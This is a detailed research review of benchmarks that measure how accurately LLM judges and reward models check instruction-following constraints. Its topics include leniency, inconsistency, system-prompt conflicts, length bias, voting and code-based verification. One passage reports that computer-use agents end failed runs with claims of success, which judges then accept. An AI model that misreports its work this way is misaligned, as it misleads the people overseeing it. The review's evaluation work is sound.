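Lee and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and a judge that always answered yes would have been more accurate than eight of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, got only five more constraints right than always answering yes would have. Macro-F1 gives a more sensible ranking, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first. But a third of that score depends on just 33 partial cases, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's small lead over GPT-5.2 could easily be chance.

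Lee and colleagues broke down some judges' results by label, and all of these judges did best on "yes", worse on "no", and worst on "partial". Most judges called a partly satisfied constraint "yes" more often than "partial". IF-RewardBench counts any omission as a violation, so a judge that did the same there would miss violations. This may explain some of the low negative F1 scores, although nobody labelled the violations in IF-RewardBench by how complete they were.

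#### Verdicts that change between runs

For the repeated runs, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and let the model's output vary randomly, as it does in normal use. The share of verdicts that change at least once rises with the number of runs. They also report how often any two runs disagree, which is 2.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 18.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. At GPT-5.2's rate, if a judge checked a training group of eight responses with five constraints each, about three of its 40 verdicts would differ on a second run.

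Other judges are more consistent, at least on other material. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. Experts wrote those criteria for professional tasks, and the judge chose between only two labels, which leaves less room for the verdicts to vary.

Lee and colleagues also turned off the randomness and changed the form of the task, for example by reordering the constraints or by paraphrasing the response and having people confirm that every label stayed the same. Changes to the prompt altered 2.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's. When such a change affected whether a verdict was correct, it made wrong verdicts right about as often as it made right ones wrong. So these changes mostly add noise, and a tester who used only one form of the prompt would get roughly the right average score but could be wrong about many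 individual constraints.

As with rankings, more consistent judges aren't always more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdicts least in the repeated runs, but six of the other ten settings had a higher macro-F1.

### SEQUOR: judges that found violations easier to recognise

The results so far suggest that judges are too lenient, but a test from May 2026 found the opposite. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of long conversations and tested four candidates for the judge that would score them. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it.

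| Judge | Right on violating answers | Right on satisfying answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 98.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 98.1% | 84.9% |

All four judges almost never missed a violation, but they rejected between 9% and 15% of the answers that were supposed to comply. GPT-OSS-120B has a balanced accuracy of about 94% on this test, compared with 76% on the Hard part of RubricEval.

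The scores on violations are most likely high because the models wrote the violations on purpose. This is an inference, since Canaverde and colleagues didn't compare deliberate violations with natural ones. A model told to violate "write everything in capitals" will probably write the whole answer in ordinary type, which is easy to notice. A model trying to comply is more likely to leave one heading in lower case. Natural violations often occur in responses that do nearly everything right, as with the Louvre in the guide's complaint.

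Evidence from a related task fits this explanation. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, using failures that the agents produced themselves. The judges wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, though the ratio was about two for the strongest judges. They relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss a failed run that ended with a claim of success. There is no reason to expect such a claim in an answer written to violate a constraint.

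The judges rejected many answers meant to satisfy a constraint, but some of those answers may have violated it. Breaking a constraint on purpose is easier than following it perfectly, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset by hand. If a model failed to comply and the judge noticed, the test counted the judge's correct verdict as a mistake.

The choice of constraints may also have made the judges look stricter. Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if three judges agreed about it in at least 70% of trials, which removed many unclear cases. To remove constraints that models satisfy without being asked, they also required each judge to find that at least 70% of ordinary answers failed the constraint. This favoured constraints that these judges readily mark as violated. Three of the four candidates in the table did this filtering, and the other is a reasoning version of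 one of them.

The SEQUOR result is therefore good evidence that these judges can recognise plain violations of clear constraints, one at a time, but weak evidence that they can recognise the near misses that occur in training, where the responses are attempts to comply.

### Newer judges on research reports and coding

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) introduces RuVerBench, the newest of these tests. All its labels come from humans, and it includes stronger judges than the earlier tests. Of its 2,458 items, 1,615 are about long research reports and 843 are about the work of coding agents. The judge sees one criterion at a time and answers yes or no. Scores are balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain.

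| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges here are about as accurate as people, while Gemini-3-Pro was clearly less accurate than people on IF-RewardBench. Newer models explain only part of this difference, because the human scores also differ. The estimates for IF-RewardBench imply a balanced accuracy of about 81% for people, well below the figures in this table. Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to verify, while IF-RewardBench kept criteria about tone and persona. The human scores for RuVerBench also appear to come from the same two groups whose labels the researchers reconciled to produce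 the final labels, in which case any mistake that both groups made would count as correct.

The leading judges commonly made two kinds of mistake. They sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance, as in MCJudgeBench, and sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key, and the agent refuses but mentions a confidential rule from its system prompt. The criterion is whether the agent kept the system prompt confidential. The judge wrongly answered yes because the agent had protected the key.

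A judge's strictness also depends on the kind of task. On coding work, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing required steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict judge. A developer who measured a judge's leniency on one kind of task could therefore be wrong about whether it is too strict or too lenient on another.

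## Which constraints and situations cause the errors

Scores differ widely between kinds of instruction, which averages don't show. Wen and colleagues' IF-RewardBench, published in March 2026, gives separate ranking scores for single requests, longer conversations and instructions with a system prompt. Each cell below shows Kendall's tau-b with the checklist, then without it.

| Judge | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts |
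|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.244 / 0.189 | 0.259 / 0.163 | 0.352 / 0.035 |

### Finding the constraints

The results for single requests give only mixed support to Wen and colleagues' suggestion that judges have trouble finding the constraints. Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank these responses about as well without the checklist as with it, so they seem to find the constraints well enough when one message contains them all. Comparing two responses may also compensate for some of the constraints they miss.

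In conversations, all five judges do worse without the checklist, perhaps because they must collect the constraints from several messages and work out which ones still apply.

RubricEval supports this explanation. Its judges receive the constraint to check, and Pan and colleagues found in March 2026 that conversations tended to be easier to judge than other instructions. On the Hard part, 8 of the 12 judges had their highest balanced accuracy on conversations. Long exchanges are apparently not hard to judge once somebody has established what the user wants.

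Much of GLM-4.6's fall from 0.409 to 0.189 on system prompts probably has a cause other than the judge failing to find constraints, although the fall looks like an even clearer case of that.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Fifty of the 247 instructions with a system prompt come from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request. Wen and colleagues report separate scores for these 50, all without the checklist. The last column gives an estimated average for the remaining instructions, assuming that every instruction counts equally.

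| Judge | All 247 | 50 from IHEval | Other 197 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.489 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.208 | −0.474 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.189 | −0.568 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.035 | −0.454 | 0.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.039 | −0.489 | 0.17 |

Without the IHEval items, GLM-4.6 would score about 0.38 on system prompts, slightly better than its 0.359 on single requests. So most of its apparent difficulty with system prompts comes from those items, which make up a fifth of the instructions. Wen and colleagues don't give separate checklist scores for the other 197 instructions, so it is unclear how much a checklist would still help with those.

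In one IHEval item, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. Response A is one sentence in double quotation marks, while Response B is two long sentences in single quotation marks. The checklist follows the system prompt, so A satisfies all three requirements and B satisfies only the requirement to write at least one sentence.

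Gemini-3-Flash chose A because system prompts usually have the highest priority. GPT-5-mini chose B, which followed the user's requirements and gave more substantial reasons to visit. GLM-4.6 also chose B, reasoning that although A followed the system prompt, the user's latest and more specific instructions normally come first.

#### Inability or a different rule

GLM-4.6 clearly identified what each response had done. The scores suggest this is typical, because a judge that couldn't tell the responses apart would score around zero. If there were no ties, GLM-4.6's score of −0.568 would mean that it ranked about 78% of the pairs in the wrong order. It could hardly be wrong so consistently without detecting the differences and applying the opposite priority. Of the 16 judges that Wen and colleagues tested on these items, 14 had negative scores.

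The judging prompt may have encouraged this. It asks which assistant "follows the user's instructions better" and shows the system prompt in a separate block, but it doesn't say whether the system prompt or the user has priority. A judge that took the question literally would choose B. The prompt for judges with a checklist, by contrast, describes the system prompt as rules that the assistant must satisfy throughout the dialogue.

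The wording can't explain everything, because Skywork still got −0.489, and it is a discriminative reward model, which scores a response without a written question about it. Perhaps its training pairs favoured responses that did what the user had just asked, but this is a guess.

The two judges with positive scores don't seem to follow a fixed rule either. In another published example, the system prompt requires three bullet points and some words in capitals, while the user wants five bullet points and no capitals. Gemini-3-Flash gave priority to the user's instructions this time, and its stated reason was that the user's latest message was closer to the task.

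Models that write responses have a similar weakness. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that they don't reliably prioritize the system prompt over the user's instructions, even in simple formatting conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tested 32 model configurations, found that models handled conflicts better when the user openly challenged the system's rule than when an ordinary-looking request happened to break it. The Algiers user never mentions the system prompt, so that case would be hard for judges if they behave like the models that write responses.

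A simple test would be to state the priority in the judging prompt and rerun the 50 items. Wen and colleagues don't report such a test. For now, the negative scores show what these judges prefer when they aren't told the priority. That is still a serious problem in training, because a developer who used GLM-4.6 with this judging prompt would be rewarding a model for ignoring its system prompt.

### Types of constraint

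To compare types of constraint, Wen and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a correlation between a judge's verdicts and the correct labels. With the same counts as for F1 ($h$ violations flagged and $m$ missed, $s$ satisfied constraints passed and $f$ wrongly flagged), it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{hs - fm}{\sqrt{(h+f)(h+m)(s+f)(s+m)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. In the museum example, the judge that misses the Louvre in response C scores 0.82.

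Wen and colleagues chose this measure because some types of constraint are violated more often than others, but it only partly corrects for this difference. A judge that finds 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of satisfied constraints has an MCC of 0.68 if violations make up a quarter of all constraints, and 0.56 if they make up a tenth. A type with few violations can therefore look harder to judge than it is.

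The judges generally did better on Numerical and Format constraints, where the standard is fairly explicit. They did worst on Style and on Situation, which covers personas and imagined scenes. Wen and colleagues say this is because such constraints require an understanding of social context.

Pan and colleagues also broke down their results by type. They used plain accuracy and four judges, mostly from 2025 or earlier. The table shows some of the 13 types.

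| Type of constraint | GPT-OSS-120B | o3-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 86.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% | 66.3% |
| Role or persona | 81.6% | 77.6% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Format and structure | 86.1% | 84.9% | 75.9% | 66.8% |
| Conditional logic | 84.8% | 80.9% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| Quantity limits | 86.6% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| Style and tone | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
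| Order of elements | 94.7% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 61.3% |
| All 13 types | 86.2% | 81.4% | 77.5% | 71.2% |

Pan and colleagues describe format and structure as consistently difficult, which seems to contradict IF-RewardBench, but they compare each constraint type with the average for its own group. The group containing format and structure also includes quantity limits and order, on which most of the judges do better. Compared with all constraints, format is about average in difficulty, and o3-mini does better on it than it does overall.

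The results for style differ more. Style and tone constraints are slightly easier than average in RubricEval but among the hardest in IF-RewardBench. This may be partly because the benchmarks define their categories differently. For example, RubricEval counts a request for a travelogue video script as format, while IF-RewardBench puts genre under Style.

The selection of items probably matters too, because RubricEval leaves out every constraint on which its four base judges agreed at the first stage. If judges nearly always recognise valid JSON, few JSON constraints will be included, and the remaining format constraints will be unusually hard. The table therefore compares constraint types only on disputed cases, which tends to make the types look more alike.

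The two benchmarks agree most clearly on personas. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a response fits a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, and it isn't obvious how many confident sentences she could say before it no longer fits.

The choice of judge can matter more than the type of constraint. On constraints about the order of elements, GPT-OSS-120B is right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%. That gap is much larger than the differences between most constraint types for either judge.

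#### Sequences and conditions

Wen and colleagues also found lower scores for Chain constraints, which set out a sequence of tasks, and Selection constraints, where a condition determines what applies. The judge has to understand this structure before it can check anything. Pan and colleagues found that compositional instructions were the hardest and give a similar explanation. Of the 12 judges they tested, 9 got their lowest macro-F1 on the Hard compositional items.

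By balanced accuracy, however, compositional instructions were hardest for only five of the judges and easiest for four, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. Macro-F1 depends more on the mix of labels, so an uneven mix among the 110 compositional items could explain much of the apparent difficulty. Conditional logic is also about average in the table above. Judges may well find sequences and conditions harder, but the effect is less certain than either paper suggests.

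### Longer checklists and stronger writers

Ranking scores on IF-RewardBench fall as the number of constraints grows and when a conversation has four or more turns. The main exception is a dip for instructions with two turns and fewer than three constraints, which Wen and colleagues traced to the conflicts in IHEval.

A longer checklist could overload a judge, but it would make ranking harder even if the judge were equally accurate on every constraint, because each additional verdict could create a false difference between two responses. Suppose a judge with a checklist gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong. The table shows how often it would order two responses correctly and incorrectly; the rest would be ties.

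| Constraints | Constraints on which the responses differ | Right order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 3% |
| 5 | 1 | 66% | 8% |
| 8 | 1 | 62% | 13% |
| 5 | 3 | 97% | under 1% |

There is also some evidence that models make more errors when they check many constraints at once. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B's balanced accuracy was about 7 points lower when it checked a whole list together than when it checked one constraint at a time.

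In MCJudgeBench (May 2026), Lee and colleagues found that most judges changed their verdicts between identical runs more often when an instruction had two constraints than when it had more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception and changed few verdicts regardless of the number of constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may divide the task into clearer parts, while two broad constraints may leave more room for doubt about partial compliance.

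This doesn't contradict IF-RewardBench, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. The benchmark also has only 141 instructions, so there can't be many for each number of constraints. Lee and colleagues did find some differences between types of constraint. When they reworded the prompt or the response, several judges were least stable when judging whether a response was faithful to its source material.

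The last row of the table suggests why responses from stronger models are harder to rank. A judge can make a mistake and still correctly rank two responses that differ on three of five constraints, but a single mistake can produce a tie if they differ on only one. Wen and colleagues divided the models that wrote their responses into four groups by strength, and judges ranked the stronger models' responses less accurately. The researchers think this is because these responses are better and vary less.

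Subtler violations could have the same effect, and nobody has separated the two explanations. The evidence on the strongest writers is also fairly limited, because they supplied relatively few of the preference graphs. Still, a developer training a strong model should probably expect a judge to do worse than its average score.

### Constraints that people read differently

Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear constraint. In one MCJudgeBench item, a user describes a violent video game and asks for an age rating, with an unemotional explanation of no more than 50 characters. The user also says to output "R-rated" if the game is R-rated. The response is "R-rated", with no explanation.

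The annotators marked three constraints as violated: giving an explanation, keeping it within 50 characters, and keeping it unemotional. Because the response gave no explanation, a judge could reasonably decide that it didn't break the length constraint, but the benchmark would count that as a missed violation.

The instructions to judges and annotators can also differ. When a user asks for a particular length, such as 100 words, Wen and colleagues instruct the judge to accept anything from 90% to 110% of the target. Their published annotation guidelines don't include this tolerance and count any error as a violation. The judge could therefore accept a 95-word response that an annotator marks as a violation, even though both followed their instructions.

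Yes-or-no verdicts also work poorly for constraints that a response can partly meet. If the museum guide sounds tired in the first sentence and cheerful in the second, a strict reader would fail the response and a lenient one might pass it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts may not suit Situation and Style constraints.

But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the people in the human baseline, who interpreted the same constraints and hadn't made the labels, should have done about as badly as the judges. Instead, the gap between them and the judges was widest on Situation and Style.

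### Why dedicated reward models rank so poorly

Dedicated reward models did badly on every kind of instruction in IF-RewardBench. On a scale where guessing scores zero, Skywork, the best of them on average, scored 0.153 on single requests and 0.205 on conversations. This may be because reward models rely on length and style, which are almost useless cues in this benchmark. The responses to each instruction come from one model, and the better response in a pair is only about 2% longer on average.

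#### Evidence that reward models use length and style

Good evidence shows that reward models respond to length, though they don't always prefer longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length, then expanded the correct answer, to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it had been expanded.

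All five reward models failed this test. An older one, based on DeBERTa, preferred long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data may have overcorrected. They also found that scores depended on how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models, another cue that is much less useful when one model writes all the responses.

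*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models gave longer maths answers lower scores. This is weaker evidence because the longer answers may have differed in other ways.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that, besides length, reward models favour confident answers, agreement with the user and even redundant whitespace. Many of these cues are related to one another and carry some information about quality. Longer responses, for example, win more often in human preference data, so training on that data can teach a reward model to favour length. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, write that most attempts to reduce reliance on such cues don't directly encourage a reward model to account for the prompt's intent.

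The closest parallel to IF-RewardBench is RM-Bench, an earlier test that controls for style. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models perform close to chance on RM-Bench's hard setting, where style doesn't help them find the better response.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers on reward models' internal states to see what information those states contained. For one 8B reward model, the classifier identified complex responses with 91.1% accuracy and correct ones with 72.6%. This could mean that the reward model gives more weight to complexity than to correctness, but the evidence is less convincing than it looks.

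However, an ordinary Llama model with no reward training had a similar gap, 89.1% against 69.4%. Five reward models also had the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%, which suggests that the classifier may simply have chosen the more common label. Even if a model's internal state contains some information, the model may not use it in the score.

#### Evidence that they also use the prompt

Reward models' scores depend partly on the prompt. In Zhou and Li's RMGAP benchmark, where the best of the four responses depends on the prompt, a judge that didn't use the prompt would get exactly 50% of pairs right and choose the best response 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% and 49.2%. But the differences in style were often obvious, so these results don't show that the model would detect that a response was one sentence over a limit.

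In Wen and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.1% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response often answers a different instruction. So this reward model can usually detect a response that addresses the wrong task, even though it does little better than chance when all the responses address the right one.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) describes a more direct way to measure reliance on the prompt: score each response again with the wrong prompt and see how far the score falls. A large fall would show that the score depends on the prompt. But a wrong prompt usually changes the topic as well as the constraints, so a reward model could pass this test and still overlook a word limit.

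#### Other possible causes

Wen and colleagues interpret the low scores as poor generalisation by dedicated reward models, but a comparison with general models of similar size makes this less clear. Without a checklist, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.000 and Qwen-3-8B scored 0.097, both below Skywork. The 70B reward model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 also scored higher than the general model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Reward training may have helped in these cases, and much of the gap to Gemini-3-Flash could come from the weaker models that the reward models were built on.

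A discriminative reward model also has to score a response without writing out any reasoning, which must make it hard to count words or check ten titles in turn. But RRM-32B and RM-R1 write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and they did even worse than Skywork, so a lack of written reasoning can't be the only problem.

The idea that reward models fail on IF-RewardBench because it removes their usual cues therefore remains a conjecture. The evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the models are too weak to check several constraints. One could test the conjecture by taking a response that satisfies every constraint, changing a single detail so that it violates one, and seeing how often the reward model's score falls. The two versions would have almost the same length and style, so a reward model that relied only on length and style would do no better than chance.

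## Methods that make judges more accurate

A developer can make a judge more accurate by training a new one or by changing how the existing one works, such as letting it reason for longer or using code for some checks. Most experiments with these methods measure how well the judge detects violations, and only a few measure how well it ranks responses. Better detection doesn't always improve ranking. If all eight responses to the museum request name the Louvre and the judge misses every mention, correcting those eight verdicts greatly improves detection but leaves the order unchanged.

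### One constraint at a time or the whole list

A judge with a checklist can check each constraint in a separate call or give all its verdicts in one pass. Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches on part of RubricEval (March 2026), their benchmark of single constraints labeled by language models. They also tested whether writing a reason before each verdict helps. The table shows balanced accuracy.

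| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with reasons | 82.17% | 77.38% |
| One at a time, verdicts only | 75.47% | 68.95% |
| Whole list, with reasons | 70.44% | 69.90% |
| Whole list, verdicts only | 63.40% | 60.95% |

Judges are 7 to 9 percentage points more accurate when they write reasons for their judgments. When GPT-4.1 writes reasons, it is about 12 points more accurate if it checks constraints one at a time rather than together. The difference is largest for conversations (83.5% against 57.9%) and almost disappears for instructions with a system prompt (81.5% against 79.7%). Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to overlook a constraint when checking several at once.

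The benchmark's design probably exaggerates this advantage. The four base judges had disagreed on every item when they checked whole lists. GPT-4.1 was one of them, and the Easy labels come from the judges' separate checks with reasons, so GPT-4.1's best result partly measures how well it reproduces its own verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B had no role in the labelling, so its smaller advantage of 7.5 points is better evidence.

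Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it uses no labels. Three judges assessed the same responses to instructions from CFBench, an instruction-following benchmark. When they checked whole lists of constraints without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the constraints as satisfied and GPT-4o marked 80%. When they checked each constraint separately and gave reasons, the range across the three judges narrowed to between 62% and 74%. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts were more accurate, but at least one of the original scores must have been badly wrong.

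Separate checks are expensive. For eight responses and an average IF-RewardBench checklist of 5.38 constraints, they take about 43 calls instead of eight.

#### The case for one pass

In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that the better procedure depends on the judge. They tested general models on four sets of instructions. The labels came from people for three sets and from code for the fourth. The table shows the average of positive and negative F1 across all four sets.

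| Judge | Long reasoning | One at a time | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | yes | 0.857 | 0.855 |
| o4-mini | yes | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.794 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | no | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | no | 0.668 | 0.641 |

Three of the four reasoning models do slightly better with the whole list, and Gemini-3-Pro does about equally well either way. The other models do better with separate checks. Wen and colleagues think that several constraints make the task harder, but that a model that reasons at length can use the list to see how they relate. The two studies agree about GPT-4.1 and Qwen models without long reasoning, but Pan and colleagues tested no reasoning models in this comparison. GPT-4.1 also loses much less from seeing the whole list in Wen and colleagues'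 study, which fits the suspicion that RubricEval's selection of items exaggerates the loss.

Wen and colleagues used the one-pass procedure for IF-RewardBench because it costs less and benefits reasoning models, but it puts other models at a disadvantage. In the IF-CRITIC tests, Llama-3.3-70B's negative F1 averaged 0.57 when it checked each constraint separately and 0.52 when it checked the whole list at once. The procedure is therefore probably one reason the model scored low at detecting violations on IF-RewardBench.

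#### Long material

RuVerBench (June 2026) suggests that the length of the material matters too. Peng and colleagues used a fifth of the benchmark to test how checking several criteria per call affects a judge's accuracy. On research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.3 points in balanced accuracy to a loss of 6.5. On records of coding agents' work, which average about 49,400 tokens, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call. The open model Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria and 31 with four, although it reasons at length.

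The exact losses are uncertain because this part of the benchmark has only about 170 coding items, roughly 30 of them violations, and the score weights four categories equally. The smallest category may have only three violations, so a single changed verdict could move the overall score by about 4 points. Still, losses of 20 or 30 points are too large to explain this way.

Batching saves the most money on long records, because separate checks make the judge reread the record for each criterion, but long records are also where batching reduces accuracy most. Responses in IF-RewardBench average only about 1,260 characters, so these losses probably don't apply there. For responses of that length, the evidence favours one pass for reasoning models and separate checks for other models. All of this evidence concerns detection, and none of the experiments compares the rankings that the two procedures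 produce.

### Reasoning and majority votes

IF-RewardBench shows how longer reasoning affects ranking. Wen and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of two models, then turned it back on, had each model judge the same material several times, and took the majority vote. The table shows Kendall's tau-b.

| Procedure | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, no checklist | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, no checklist |
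|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long reasoning | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.106 |
| Reasoning, one judgment | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Three votes | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| Five votes | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| Seven votes | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |
| Nine votes | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Turning off reasoning lowers GLM-4.6's score by a third when it has the checklist. The drop is only 6% without the checklist, perhaps because reasoning can't help much with constraints that the judge never found or with a wrong view of whose instructions take priority.

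Five votes raise GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484, and further votes add nothing. Five votes cost five times as much as one, and the score is still below the 0.519 that GPT-5-mini achieved with one judgment. For Qwen-3-32B with the checklist, the gain from voting is barely measurable. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore compare voting with using a better judge.

#### Why more votes stop helping

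If a judge has probability $p$ of giving the correct verdict on a constraint and its runs are independent, the probability that a majority of $k$ votes is correct (for odd $k$) is

$$P_k=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

If each independent vote is correct with probability $p = 0.7$, the majority is correct with probability 0.78 for three votes, 0.84 for five and 0.90 for nine. But when $p$ is 0.3, the probability falls to 0.22, 0.16 and 0.10. Voting therefore reduces random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely.

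RuVerBench shows both effects. On coding work, using three to five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's balanced accuracy by about 3 to 4 points, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose by 0.6 points with three votes and fell by 3.6 with nine. Peng and colleagues also grouped the criteria by whether GPT-OSS-120B usually judged them correctly. On the 19.8% that it usually judged wrongly, its verdicts were correct 10.5% of the time with one vote, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine. The 0% was inevitable because the researchers had used the same nine runs to form the groups.

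On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points from voting. Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five votes and checking whether more votes are worth the money.

Combining votes from different models might correct mistakes that one model makes consistently. On average, the errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding work. But a panel can be less accurate than its strongest member. In Pan and colleagues' trial on disputed constraints, the majority vote of four judges was right less often than o3 alone.

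#### Stricter wording

Changing the judging prompt takes almost no effort. Peng and colleagues tested a strict prompt that told the judge to accept only explicit and complete compliance, and a flexible one that told it to accept equivalent wording. On coding work, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible prompt helped only one of the six judges.

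A strict prompt presumably helps a judge that accepts too much and harms one that is already strict enough. Its effect also depends on the material, since it slightly lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on research reports. A developer would need some labelled examples from the intended task to choose between prompts.

### Code and formal checks

Language models often miscount words, but code counts them reliably. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built NSVIF, a system that decides which constraints to check with code and writes that code. It treats the instruction as a constraint-satisfaction problem, in which the response must make a logical formula true.

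For the museum request, the formula is simply $c_1 \land c_2 \land c_3$, where $\land$ means "and". Conditions need a longer formula. In the earlier painting example, an animal calls for a description in English and no animal calls for one in Chinese. If $a$ stands for an animal, $e$ for English and $z$ for Chinese, the formula is

$$(a \rightarrow e) \land (\lnot a \rightarrow z)$$

The system works in four steps:

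1. A language model lists the constraints and writes the formula as a program for Z3, a tool that checks logical statements.
2. The model labels each constraint as logical, if code can check it, or semantic, if it depends on meaning.
3. For a logical constraint, the model writes and runs a Python program. For a semantic one, it writes a short prompt and asks a language model for a verdict.
4. Z3 combines the results. If the response fails, NSVIF reports which constraint it violated and how.

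In the museum example, code would count the sentences and search for "Louvre", and a language model would judge whether the voice sounds tired. A text search will always find the word "Louvre" in response C's complaint.

#### Results

Su and colleagues tested the system in January 2026 on 820 English writing tasks. The outputs satisfied the whole instruction in 391 cases and violated it in 429. The instructions combine eight types of logical constraint with requirements about topic and tone. Su and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for all the language-model work. The F1 scores below treat satisfying outputs as the positive class.

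| Method | F1 | Violating outputs accepted | Satisfying outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as an ordinary judge | 69.1% | 347 of 429 | 2 of 391 |
| Several GPT-4.1 roles that debate | 78.9% | 117 of 429 | 60 of 391 |
| NSVIF without code checks | 84.0% | 81 of 429 | 49 of 391 |
| Full NSVIF | 94.8% | 23 of 429 | 18 of 391 |

The ordinary judge is hardly better than one that accepts everything, which would score about 65%. Judging from the counts, the full system raises negative F1 from 0.32 to 0.95. More than half the improvement in positive F1 comes from splitting the instruction into constraints and combining the verdicts formally, and the rest comes from code.

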